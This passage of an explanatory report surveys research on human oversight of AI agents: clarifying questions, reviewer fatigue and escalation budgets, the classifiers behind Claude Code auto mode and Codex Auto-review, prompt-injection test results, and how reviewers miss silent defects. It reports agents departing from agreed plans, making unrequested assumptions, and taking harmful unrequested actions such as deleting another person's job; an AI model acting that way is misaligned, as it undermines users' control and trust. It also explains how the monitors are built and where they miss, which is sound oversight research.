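| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 67.3% | 1.3% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% |

The models failed in different ways. On the database tasks, GPT-5.4 asked about only 23% of the gaps and made its own assumptions about the rest. Gemini asked about 59%, but nearly two thirds of its questions were irrelevant.

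Asking questions and agreeing on a plan at the start can't replace questions along the way. When Trinh and colleagues let Claude Opus 4.6 ask questions about the database tasks but not look at the databases, the share of gaps it found fell from 61% to 11%. Most gaps became apparent only once the agent had started work. At the clinic, too, nobody thinks to mention the folder of scanned post until the agent fails to find a letter.

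The test is harsher than most real work. An agent fails the whole task if it misses a single gap, and the designers chose gaps that it can't fill by guessing. A real user might also spot a wrong assumption in the result and correct it. Trinh and colleagues tested models from the spring of 2026, and newer ones may do better. The researchers also trained a smaller model by rewarding it for asking relevant questions. It then asked better ones and solved more tasks, including in the domain it had not trained on.

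An agent that rarely involves a person may still be cooperating well. In *Who Takes the Lead?*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) had an agent and a person share a maze, where either could win for the team by reaching the target. At each turn the agent decided who would move. Three models that could solve such mazes alone, including GPT 5.6 Sol, almost always took the first move themselves unless the person was closer to the target, in which case they gave it to the person about 80% of the time. A weaker model, which solved only 22% of mazes alone, involved the person about equally often wherever the two stood. The study is small, and four of its authors played the human part.

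The maze was easier than office work in one important way, because the agent could see the whole map and both positions, and so could work out what the person had to offer. The clinic's agent has no such map of what the nurse knows. An agent that could predict a rejection could ask first, but agents are also poor at predicting how people will receive their work. Hayati, Setiani and colleagues (2026), in *Kolab*, recorded professionals working with agents and then had models predict whether the person would adopt, change or reject each contribution. GPT-6 scored 51.3 out of 100 on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms.

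Even a well-timed question is useless if the user can't answer it. A nurse, for example, may not know which billing code the insurer prefers, and the specialist who does know may not be in the conversation. *Asking What Matters* (2026) considers whether users can answer a question in its study of unclear programming requests.

### Who decides what, and how much expertise it takes

A second study, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. It used a model to list the meaningful decisions in each session and classify each one as the user's or Claude's. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and when it counts as done, but only about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and what code to write.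 A typical session had about four turns, and each prompt led to around ten actions.

The model also rated how well the user understood the task, on a five-point scale from novice to expert, based on how precisely they gave directions, what they asked Claude to verify, and who tended to correct whom. The rating has little to do with job titles. An accountant who has never programmed in Python but knows exactly which reconciliation rules a script must enforce counts as an expert on that script.

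An expert's prompt typically led to about 12 actions, compared with about 5 for a novice's, but much of this gap seems to come from differences in the work. After Anthropic adjusted for the kind and value of the task, the month, the user's occupation and the model family, each step up the expertise scale was associated with 9% more actions. Over the four steps from novice to expert, that would compound to about 41%, compared with an unadjusted difference of 140%.

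Experts also succeeded more often. Anthropic counted a session as a verified success if the model judged that the user had achieved their goal and the transcript contained firm evidence, such as passing tests, saved code or the user's own confirmation. Novices had verified success in 15% of sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or higher. Novices had at least partial success in 77% of sessions, compared with 91% to 92% for users rated intermediate or higher. These comparisons adjust for the type of work and several other differences.

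Most of the benefit comes from a working grasp of the task, and deep mastery adds only a little more. The difference was especially clear in sessions that ran into trouble, where novices gave up with no code written 19% of the time, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. Programming experience mattered less. In sessions that produced code, people in software occupations reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for people in other occupations. If the same holds at the clinic, a nurse who understands insurance requests could steer the agent through most of them nearly as well as the billing specialist.

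This conclusion calls for caution because a model rated both expertise and success from the same transcript, so the ratings aren't independent. A user may look more expert because the session went smoothly. Asking Claude to run tests can also raise the expertise rating and, if the tests pass, provide the evidence for verified success. Anthropic checked its ratings against automatic usage records and a stronger model, but neither check removes this overlap.

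Second, the study measures whether people achieved what they set out to do, but an expert may set out to do something better, and the study has no information about what happened after the session. A nurse might finish a request that looks complete, but the specialist would have known that this insurer rejects requests worded that way. Based on the transcripts, both their sessions would count as successes. Mastery could therefore matter more than the figures suggest wherever mistakes take weeks to surface.

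### How professional developers worked in late 2025

Usage records show what people typed and clicked. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (Huang, Reyna and colleagues, 2025) is a useful source on why they did so. The title refers to vibe coding, in which a person trusts the agent's code without reviewing it carefully. Between August and October 2025, the researchers watched 13 experienced developers work on tasks of their own choosing and surveyed 99 others.

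All 11 of the observed developers who were building something new kept control of the design. Eight wrote the plan themselves, two revised a draft from the agent, and one had the agent polish a plan the developer had written. Two of the plans had more than 70 steps, but the developers using them never let the agent carry out more than six at a time. Across the group, the typical developer gave the agent about two steps per prompt rather than letting it run through an agreed plan.

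Familiarity with the work changed how the developers supervised the agent. Nine working in their own field reviewed every change it made. Three working outside their field didn't necessarily read the code, but they closely watched the agent's decisions and the program's behaviour, and two of them rejected extra software that the agent tried to install. This second approach can catch a program that visibly misbehaves, but it is less likely to catch one that runs well and does the wrong thing.

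Survey respondents mostly found agents good at following a well-defined plan (28 agreed and 2 disagreed) and bad at complex tasks (16 agreed and 3 disagreed). Twelve said agents could not replace human expertise or decisions, and nobody said they could. Respondents disagreed about high-level planning, with 23 finding agents unsuitable for it and 13 finding them useful, often for talking through ideas.

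The study describes careful developers at one point in time. The researchers watched each developer for only 45 minutes, and people probably take more care when someone is watching. Practice has since changed. Baumann and colleagues found that the share of sessions in which the agent wrote nearly all the code rose from under 20% in February 2026 to more than half in the months before September. Their figure doesn't show whether anyone read the code, and it comes from open-source developers, so it doesn't contradict the earlier study. But it does mean that assigning two steps at a time may no longer be typical.

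### Joint work compared with an agent alone

Steering takes time, so it should produce better results than leaving the agent alone. Researchers began to test this around 2024 with systems built for joint work. *Cocoa* (Feng, August and colleagues, 2024) put the plan in a shared document, where a scientist and an agent could write and carry out the steps together. CowPilot, a system for web browsing, let the user pause the agent at each step, reject its action or take a different one. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues write in a review of this work that Cocoa, CowPilot and Magentic-UI all performed better with a person involved than fully autonomous approaches did.

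Results like Magentic-UI's depend heavily on the experiment's design. A language model played the user. In one version it was a stronger model than the one running the agents, and in the other it had a human-written plan for each task. Both versions improved accuracy. When the agents produced no final answer, the simulated user supplied one. The experiment shows that agents can use good advice, but real users may not be able to give it.

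*Collaborative Gym* (Shao, Samuel and colleagues, 2024) tested agents with both real and simulated users. The person and the agent worked in a shared space and could send messages at any time. Real users preferred the best joint results to those of an autonomous agent in 86% of cases for travel plans, 74% for data analysis and 66% for summaries of related research. People may favour a plan they helped to make, so a preference is weaker evidence than a measured gain. Poor communication caused problems in 65% of the sessions with real users. With simulated users, joint work sometimes failed to produce a result within the step limit. In these simulated sessions, a basic collaborative agent running on GPT-4o scored higher than the autonomous one on travel plans (0.64 against 0.59) but lower on data analysis (0.31 against 0.41).

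These experiments used GPT-4o and other models of its time, which today's agents far surpass. The gains may have come largely from people making up for weaknesses that have since disappeared. *CentaurEval*, by Luo, Ni and colleagues (2025), has the same limitation. It gave 45 computer science students and recent graduates programming tasks to solve in an hour. They solved 18.9% of the tasks alone and 31.1% with an agent, while the agent alone solved 0.67%. The researchers deliberately kept only tasks that the models of mid-2025 could hardly ever solve, so the useful comparison is between people with and without the agent. Luo and colleagues expect that better agents may solve some of these tasks unaided.

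Tests from 2026 are fewer and less direct. In *Workspace-Bench 1.0* (2026), 20 experts who could use agents met clearly more of the grading criteria for office tasks than autonomous agents did, at every level of difficulty. But the study had no comparison group of experts working without agents, so the advantage may have come from the experts' own work rather than from steering. *HAS-Bench* (2026) gave the human side increasing influence over an agent's programming and research tasks. This could improve average results, but the gains differed between the two fields and were sometimes smaller at the highest level of influence. The tests used GPT-4.1, which was already an old model by then.

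Records of real work show the results of joint sessions but not what an agent would have achieved alone. In the SWE-chat data, sessions in which the agent wrote nearly all the code cost a median of $2.71 per 100 lines kept, compared with $0.92 when the developer and the agent both wrote code. The shared sessions also introduced about a third as many security flaws per line. But developers chose how to work, and someone who hands a whole project to an agent may be building a throwaway prototype.

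*Kolab* looked beyond programming, at 50 professionals from 40 occupations, including architecture and music production, who worked with agents on problems from their own jobs. They used 65.9% of the agents' contributions unchanged, changed 19.1% and rejected 15.0%. Without their involvement, about a third of the contributions would have gone into the work in a form they didn't want. The study didn't compare the final products with those of an agent working alone, so it doesn't show whether the professionals' changes improved them. Hayati and colleagues also found that people rated the collaboration somewhat lower in sessions where they and the agent worked in parallel, perhaps because of the extra coordination.

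An agent that performs well on tasks does not necessarily collaborate well. *RealCLI* (2026) found this when it compared 33 combinations of agents and settings on command-line tasks. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) attributes the problem to researchers pursuing full autonomy before they understand what good collaboration looks like. The field still lacks an experiment that compares the same current agent on the same realistic tasks with and without a real expert steering it, scored by independent graders who don't know which results had the expert's help.

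So far, the case for involving a person is strongest when the person knows something the agent can't find out. HiL-Bench shows how much that knowledge can help. Models that solved almost none of the tasks with facts missing solved most of them once they had the facts. The researchers had put those facts into the task beforehand, so nobody steered the models while they worked.

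## Deciding which actions reach a person

An agent can take thousands of actions a day, and a person can read only some of them carefully. Someone therefore has to decide which actions the agent or an automated check should escalate to a person. Each escalation uses some of that person's attention, so a system that escalates more can stop fewer harmful actions.

### Attention as a budget

A reviewer can stop a harmful action only if it reaches them and they notice the harm. The simplest model multiplies the two chances:

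chance of stopping a harmful action = chance that it is escalated × chance that the reviewer notices it

More escalation raises the first chance but tends to lower the second, because the reviewer has less time for each case and approval fatigue sets in. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions a day, 10 of them harmful, and an automated check sends the actions that look riskiest to a single reviewer. The numbers below are invented.

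| Actions escalated | Harmful actions among them | Chance the reviewer notices each | Harmful actions stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 8 | 75% | 6 |
| 200 | 9 | 50% | 4.5 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 20% | 2 |

If every action is escalated, the reviewer sees all 10 harmful actions but stops only 2. Raising the number of escalations from 50 to 200 increases the harmful actions the reviewer sees from 8 to 9, a gain of an eighth, but cuts the chance of noticing each one by a third. Extra escalation is worthwhile only when the chance that a harmful action reaches the reviewer rises by a larger proportion than the chance that the reviewer notices it falls.

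The example also depends on a check that ranks actions well. If the check picked 50 actions at random, the reviewer would receive one harmful action every two days on average and would sometimes miss it. Reviewing everything would then work better, even with a tired reviewer.

Even an accurate check can overwhelm a reviewer at real workloads. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that a check that wrongly flags 1% of harmless actions produces 10,000 false alarms per million, which would take about 83 hours to review at 30 seconds each. It also cites a 2025 experiment in which targeted escalation improved detection by about 15% over blanket oversight, at the same 1% rate of false alarms.

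*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for when agents outpace their reviewers and scrutiny becomes reflexive. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) provides some evidence of this decline in real work. It analysed 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes from agents, and reports that approval rose while scrutiny declined. Rising approval alone could mean that the agents improved or that reviewers learned what to expect. Refusals also fell later in a session in Anthropic's planted-command test, which doesn't have that ambiguity.

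### A simulated reviewer who gets tired

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, built a simulation of this trade-off. The simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action until the number of reviews, n, passes a capacity, C. After that, the chance of catching one falls by two percentage points with each review, down to a minimum of 20%:

chance of catching a dangerous action = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))

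With a capacity of 25, the reviewer is perfect for the first 25 reviews and reaches the 20% minimum at the 65th.

Turan labelled 125 possible coding-agent actions: 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as ones to block. Fixed rules and a language model gave each action a risk score from 0 to 100, and the simulation escalated every action whose score reached a chosen threshold. Turan then varied the threshold to find the escalation rate that let the fewest dangerous actions through.

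| Reviewer's capacity | Best escalation rate | Dangerous actions let through at that rate | Let through when everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

These rates are far too high to guide ordinary work. Turan counts both "needs approval" and "block" as dangerous, so two thirds of the test actions count as dangerous. An agent that mostly does harmless things would probably need a much lower rate.

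No human reviewers took part, and Turan stresses that the advantage of partial escalation follows from the assumed fatigue curve. The curve also overstates how well fresh reviewers catch dangerous actions, since the testers in Anthropic's study approved most dangerous commands even early on. It may underestimate reviewers later, because the simulated reviewer never recovers after a break.

The simulation is still useful for showing what happens when a designer ignores reviewer fatigue. Turan also calculated which policy would have the lowest penalty if the reviewer never made mistakes, with a penalty of 1 for a false alarm and 50 for letting through an action that should be blocked. That policy escalated almost everything.

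People may also disagree about which actions are risky enough to escalate. Turan had a language model label the 125 actions in three roles. It called 87 of them safe in the "pragmatic" role but only 45 in the "cautious" role. Real people may differ less or more, but the organisation has to choose how much risk to accept whenever it sets a threshold.

### How an automated reviewer sorts actions

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most approval prompts with the automated check from Anthropic's planted-command test. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes how it worked in late November 2026. The harness first applies the user's permission rules, but auto mode suspends any "allow" rule broad enough to let the agent run any code. The harness then allows read-only actions and most edits to files in the project folder, which developers can usually inspect and undo later. A second language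 model, the classifier, judges nearly everything else, including most shell commands and network requests.

The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's tool calls, except simple lookups. The harness removes the agent's explanations and tool results. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, explains that this prevents the agent from persuading the classifier to make a bad decision and stops hostile text from files or web pages reaching it. The classifier also did worse in tests when it received the explanations and tool results. Without the user's messages, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked actions the user had plainly requested.

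By default, the classifier blocks actions such as sending sensitive data outside the project, permanently destroying files that existed before the session, changing live systems and merging code that no human has approved. Its decisions also depend on what the user has authorised. In one incident at Anthropic, a user asked an agent to "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name. The classifier should block this because the job might belong to someone else. It should also enforce restrictions that the user states in conversation, such as "don't push", until the user lifts them. Anthropic recommends using a permission rule instead when a restriction must hold.

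The classifier works in two stages to limit false alarms. The first makes a quick yes-or-no decision, with instructions to block when in doubt, and the second reasons at more length about the actions the first flagged. In Anthropic's tests from March, the second stage cut wrongly blocked actions from 8.5% to 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls. It also raised the share of dangerous actions that got through, from 6.6% to 17% in a set of 52 from real sessions. With so few cases, the true figure could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%, and Anthropic has since changed the classifier. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to the action.

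When the classifier blocks an action, it returns its reason to the agent, which looks for a safer way to continue, usually without asking the user. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and the approval prompts return. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the action in the prompt. Users can also look through recent blocks and allow the agent to retry one. Auto mode also encourages the agent to keep working without asking clarifying questions, so the user hears from the agent less often.

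The user therefore deals mainly with cases where the agent can't find an action that the classifier allows. This saves much effort, but the user has no chance to stop an action that the classifier wrongly allows. That may matter little for shell commands, since testers refused few of the planted commands that the classifier missed. It could matter more where the person has information that the classifier lacks. An explicit "ask" rule still produces a prompt in auto mode, so a clinic using a similar system could keep its approval step for submissions.

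On 14 August 2026, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans. In October, the company announced that it would extend the default to most Claude apps on those plans. By late November, auto mode was the starting mode for interactive terminal sessions and sessions in the VS Code editor, on every plan and provider. The exception is organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, whose sessions start with manual approval unless someone chooses otherwise.

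OpenAI's coding agent Codex has a comparable mode, called Auto-review. Codex works inside a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files it can change and whether it can use the network. When it needs to go beyond those limits, a separate reviewing agent decides whether to allow the action. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewing agent, which denied 7. Codex found a safer alternative for 4 of the 7 and stopped to ask the user about the other 3. Under manual approval, Codex would have interrupted someone for all 720.

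The reviewer approved 99.1% of real requests and denied 90.3% of artificial test cases in which the agent went beyond what the user wanted. Trębacz and colleagues caution that Auto-review doesn't guarantee security.

OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a reviewer that, unlike Anthropic's, typically receives the agent's visible messages and the results of its tools. Codex interrupts the agent's turn after 3 denials in a row, or 10 in the last 50 reviews. If the reviewer receives too many routine requests, OpenAI advises users to adjust the sandbox so that common, safe work no longer needs review.

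Anthropic commissioned the firm Trajectory Labs to compare the two products, but the test covered only hostile instructions planted in material the agent reads. No attacks succeeded against Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. Much of this gap came from the underlying models. Without a reviewer, the rates were 0.09% for the Claude models and 19.03% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Auto-review therefore prevented about two thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, while auto mode had very few to prevent.

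### Comparing real sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real work. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety monitoring had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data with Anthropic. A model then rated the harm in each session from 0 to 10 and how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. A score of 7 meant damage on the scale of deleting rows from a live database. Harm scoring 7 or higher that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The gap appeared at every severity level Anthropic tested.

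Auto mode was still optional rather than randomly assigned, so other differences between the two groups could explain the gap. The people who chose it may have had safer projects or more experience. They may also have given the agent longer and riskier tasks, in which case the comparison would understate auto mode's benefit. Manual sessions may have included harmful actions that ran under a broad "allow" rule without a person reviewing them.

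The gap could also come from differences in how often the monitoring flagged each kind of session, which Anthropic doesn't report. Suppose both modes produced 63 seriously harmful sessions in every 100,000, and the monitoring flagged them all. If it flagged 1,000 of the 100,000 manual sessions in total, 6.3% of those flagged would contain serious harm. If it flagged 2,625 of the 100,000 auto-mode sessions, perhaps because longer runs trigger more warnings, the figure would be 2.4%, even though the two modes were equally safe.

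The result fits the planted-command test, which avoided most of these problems. But the comparison of sessions can't show that auto mode reduced serious harm by more than half. To measure the effect, Anthropic could randomly assign the starting mode and count harm across all sessions, including those its monitoring didn't flag.

### What it costs to reach a target

Some agents need much more human review than others of similar accuracy. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, tested this with 16 agent systems and 750 questions about patient records. One question was whether a patient in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each agent gave a verdict and stated how confident it was. The researchers accepted verdicts above a confidence threshold and assumed that a clinician would review the rest. The reliability of the whole arrangement is then:

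reliability = share accepted × accuracy of accepted verdicts + share reviewed × accuracy of review

Half the cases were used to choose each system's threshold and the other half to test it. To pass, a system's reliability had to be at least 76%, with 95% confidence. In the first half, GPT-5.4 was right 72.8% of the time without review and Claude Sonnet 5 72.5%. But in the second half, GPT-5.4 needed review of 39.2% of cases to meet the target, while Sonnet 5 needed review of only 29.6%.

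The difference came from how well each system's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. In random pairs of one correct and one incorrect verdict, Sonnet 5 gave the correct one higher confidence about 68% of the time, compared with 60% for GPT-5.4 (counting ties as half). Random confidence scores would give 50%. Sonnet 5's accepted verdicts were therefore about 84% accurate, and GPT-5.4's about 78%, even though more of Sonnet 5's verdicts were accepted.

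The exact percentages can shift sharply because many agents use only a few confidence values, so a small change in the threshold can send a large group of cases to review. Gemini 3.1 Pro used just five values, and only full review met the target on the first half of the cases. Qwen 3.7 Plus needed 61.9% review and MiniMax M3 only 33.9%, although their unaided accuracy was identical and Qwen's confidence was more informative. Qwen needed more review because its nearest usable threshold far overshot the target. Chatrath and colleagues therefore recommend comparing systems across a range of targets.

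The study also assumed, without measuring it, that human reviewers would be right 90% of the time. Sonnet 5 would still have passed with reviewers who were right 67.7% of the time, but GPT-5.4 needed at least 80.5%. The agent that sends more cases to people therefore also needs more accurate reviewers. If accuracy falls with workload, as in Turan's simulation, a less informative confidence score both adds review hours and makes reviewers less accurate. Reviewers also receive the cases where the agent was least confident, which may be hard for people too.

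### When to take over and when to hand back

A person can also take charge of a whole task for a while and then return it to the agent. Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026), in *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, model this choice for agents whose mistakes come in clusters. In one recorded session, a coding agent tried to open a script in the wrong place, although an earlier search had found the right one. It later reported that a piece of setup was missing, although it had already read the file containing it. A mistake that stays in the context can mislead the agent again, so the model makes each incident raise the risk of more:

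current rate of incidents = background rate + effects of past incidents, which fade with time

In what statisticians call a Hawkes process, each incident makes further incidents more likely for a time. There is some support for this pattern in two sets of agent records, where predictions that used past incidents did better than predictions that didn't. The evidence is preliminary, because the test set for coding agents had only 52 incidents and the labels were provisional.

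In the model, either the agent works alone or a person directs the work with its help. Human control costs more, and each handover adds a cost, but checking reduces the chance that one incident leads to another. The researchers trained a program in a simulated environment to choose how much to check and how strongly to favour a handover.

Under the resulting policy, the person tends to take control after a cluster of incidents and hand it back to the agent after a quiet period. The current state of the work isn't enough to decide who should be in control, because the risk can remain high after someone has repaired the visible damage. While in control during a quiet period, the person gradually checks less and becomes more willing to hand the work back. In the simulation, this policy scored better than leaving either the agent or the person in charge throughout.

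The right amount of human control depends heavily on the conditions. When the agent started in charge, the person controlled the work 0.9% of the time if past incidents had half their normal effect, 46.4% if they had their normal effect, and 73.6% if they had one and a half times that effect. Raising the fixed cost of human control from 75% to 125% of its normal level cut the person's share from 76.0% to 13.7%. Higher handover costs made the policy keep whoever was already in charge for longer.

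These results come from a simulation that assumes human checking works and that the person doesn't get tired. The policy controls only how likely a handover is at each moment, so Yan and colleagues note that a critical incident may need an immediate override outside the model. An organisation would have to measure its own agent's incidents and costs before using the method to set a schedule.

The model also assumes that the supervisor learns of incidents quickly. At the clinic, the nurse would know at once if the agent opened the wrong patient's record, and could take over until several requests had gone well. But an insurer's rejections can take weeks to arrive, so a week without rejections would be a poor reason to return control to the agent.

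## Checking plans, records and finished work

A supervisor who no longer approves each action can still check the agent's plan, the record of what it did, and the result. Each can show mistakes that the others don't.

At the clinic, the plan might be to look up the patient's coverage, search the treatment notes for proof of physiotherapy and draft the request. A nurse who reads the plan can see that it leaves out the folder of scanned post and correct it before the agent starts work. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans, but an agent may still depart from a plan they accept or run into something the plan didn't cover.

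The record lists the agent's tool calls and their results, usually with the agent's own explanations. It can show that the agent opened the wrong patient's file or skipped a step, but it is often long. *HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) examined 96 records of agents working on websites and found that, on average, only about 3 of the 12 steps in a record mattered for checking the answer. The rest were steps such as loading pages, scrolling and abandoned searches. A record also doesn't list the sources that the agent should have consulted but didn't.

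The result matters most because the insurer will receive it, but it may not show how the agent reached it. For example, the sentence "the patient completed six weeks of physiotherapy" reads the same whether the agent found it in a letter or made it up.

### A test with hidden defects

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people catch mistakes in finished work that appears to be fine. Thirty-six people with at least basic Python skills used a coding agent for six short programming tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and visibly failed the supplied checks in two others. In the last two, it had a silent defect, meaning it passed the checks but broke one of the written requirements.

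Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. The instructions warned them that the supplied checks covered only basic functions. Each task ended when the code passed those checks and the participant was satisfied with it. Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 attempts, or 39%.

| Task | Silent defect | Fixed by | Mean confidence (out of 5) |
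|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicts: merge overlapping classes in the same room | Also merged classes that ran back to back | 1 of 12 (8%) | 4.08 |
| Attendance: list who attended each class | Left people out of every class after their first | 3 of 12 (25%) | 4.08 |
| Equipment: show each machine's current status | Used the first reading listed, not the latest | 4 of 12 (33%) | 4.00 |
| Waitlist: queue people by their earliest request | Used the first request listed, not the earliest | 5 of 11 (45%) | 4.27 |
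| Tags: merge labels that differ only in capital letters | Treated them as different again when sorting | 6 of 12 (50%) | 3.83 |
| Billing: total each member's charges | Ignored refunds instead of subtracting them | 9 of 12 (75%) | 4.50 |

Detection varied almost tenfold between tasks, but confidence varied little. On the Conflicts task, 11 of 12 people handed over faulty code, yet mean confidence was 4.08. Confidence was highest on Billing, where most people fixed the defect, but lowest on Tags, where half did, so it was a poor predictor of success. In 34 of the 43 attempts where the defect remained, participants rated their confidence 4 or 5.

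### Feeling careful, checking and finding the defect

To explain this gap, Dissanayake and colleagues separate three kinds of oversight that people often treat as one. Perceived oversight is how carefully and successfully a person thinks they checked. Behavioural oversight is what they did to check, such as reading the code, returning to the requirements or running tests. Effective oversight is whether they found and fixed the defect.

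In the Billing task, a participant could check the code in several ways and still miss the defect. The faulty code treated a refund as a cancelled charge and left it out of the total. Suppose a participant runs the supplied example, asks the agent to check its work, and then tests a member who has an approved charge of $50 and a cancelled charge of $20. The faulty code gives the correct total of $50. The participant may feel thorough after three checks, but none of them involved a refund. A charge of $50 followed by a refund of $50 would have exposed the defect, because the total should be zero and the code would still give $50.

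In 65 of the 71 attempts, participants did more than run the required checks, but in 23 of these the extra work was generic, such as rerunning an example or asking the agent to "check" the code without saying what for. Participants produced evidence that could have revealed the defect in only 35 attempts. They misread that evidence in 5 of these, recognised the defect but failed to fix it in 4, and repaired it in the other 26. In two more attempts, they fixed the defect without a targeted test. Of the 43 failures, therefore, 34 happened because the participant never produced the evidence they needed.

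People's ratings of their own thoroughness were more useful than their confidence ratings, at least for comparing tasks done by the same person. The 16 participants who fixed one silent defect and missed the other rated their thoroughness 0.93 points higher on average for the one they fixed. Successful attempts also took longer (10.8 minutes compared with 5.8), although some of that time was presumably spent repairing the code.

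Programming skill seemed to help as well. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, but there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

Participants fixed 28% of the silent defects in the first half of the study and 51% in the second, after they had seen the results of their first three tasks. They were no more likely to do extra checks than before, but more of those checks addressed the actual requirements. Since everyone saw their results, the study can't separate the effect of feedback from that of practice.

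A visible failure may also make people more careful for a short time. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Just six people had the second sequence, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive.

The overall 39% figure depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose, and six tasks like Conflicts would have produced a much lower figure. The tasks were also short, and at least one participant put in less effort because little was at stake. The explanation for the failures is more likely than the figure to apply elsewhere. For example, a nurse who confirms that every field in an insurance request is filled in has done a real check, but that check can't reveal that the attached letter is about an old injury.

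### Searching the record for errors

If people don't know what to test, a record of the agent's work might show them where to look. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues studied this in three experiments with 12 people each, all using Magentic-UI.

The first was the experiment described earlier, with three simultaneous tasks. Many participants concentrated on the final answer, and several opened the record only if something in the answer looked wrong. They found the record's text long and repetitive, and more of them preferred the screenshots. One participant noticed that the agent was using an unofficial website but decided, "I'm just gonna trust it."

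The record could also mislead participants. One ordered a pizza and two side dishes and read in the log that the agent had added three items to the basket, but there were only two. In the aquarium task, the agent often couldn't find the youth price and estimated it instead. This happened in six attempts, and only three participants noticed.

For the second experiment, the researchers made three shorter displays by hand. Flowchart showed the agent's main steps as a diagram. Citation gave a short written justification with links to screenshots. Specification listed the answer's requirements and the agent's assumptions, for example that a family buying museum passes would bring no guests. Participants then judged whether finished answers were right.

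| Display | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

Each display had its own tasks, which may explain some of these differences. The participants' reasons are more informative. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. One wrote that the steps "seem logical, so I would believe it is correct." A sensible sequence of steps can still contain a wrong date or a misread price, and a diagram of the sequence leaves out those details. But participants also struggled without the sequence. Those using Specification went back to the full record eight times, compared with four for Flowchart and two for Citation.

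The third experiment therefore combined the list of requirements and assumptions with the full record, so that clicking a requirement led to the relevant step and screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, half of them wrong. They used the new interface for four and the ordinary record for the other four.

| | Ordinary record | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 |
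| Mean time to identify a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s |
| Mean confidence when accepting a wrong answer (out of 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Participants found errors somewhat faster but were hardly more accurate, and they were more confident when they missed one. The study was small, so the time saving could be due to chance, and the evidence for the rise in confidence is only slightly stronger. Participants could also use a web browser, and many redid the task themselves, which may have reduced the difference in accuracy.

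The interface's green ticks may be one reason for the misplaced confidence. Each requirement got a tick if the agent reported it as met, even when the report was wrong. The approval prompt that Hossain and colleagues tested avoided this problem by taking its facts from a log of tool calls. That works for facts such as which file the agent sent, but a log can't establish that the agent understood the file.

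### Shortcuts in everyday review

Developers reviewing agents' work in their own jobs have less time and more to read than these participants. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, published in June 2026, draws on interviews with 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025. Twelve of them worked at the same company as the researchers.

The developers interviewed oversaw their agents in four ways. They set limits and standing instructions before a task, planned the work with the agent, watched it run, and reviewed what it had done. They rarely watched, perhaps because they gave the agent small tasks that it finished quickly. They talked most about reviewing finished work, which they found hard because they understood the agent's code less well than their own. Each correction also gave them more to review, since the agent might have changed other parts of the program while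 fixing the problem.

How much the developers reviewed depended on the job. One read and approved every line of code that would become part of a larger system, because colleagues relied on that developer to know how it worked. Another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes for demonstrations. But many had come to rely on four shortcuts.

One way of reviewing an agent's work was to treat its plan as a true account of what it had done. A developer who did this looked at the plan and the outcome, and said, "I don't care what it does in between." This is safe only if the agent keeps to its plan, but the most common complaint in the sessions that Tang and colleagues studied was that agents did not follow instructions.

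Developers also treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct. Test results are much quicker to read than code, and one developer thought nobody would need to look at the code at all if people took full responsibility for the tests. That condition is hard to meet. Every silent defect in *Looks Fine to Me* passed the supplied checks, and an agent that writes both the code and its tests can repeat the same misunderstanding in both.

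A third shortcut was to skim the summary of changes, the function names or a diagram the agent had drawn. Skimming can reveal a missing file or an unnecessary function, but it is much less likely to catch a defect like the one in the Conflicts task, which was a single extra character in a comparison.

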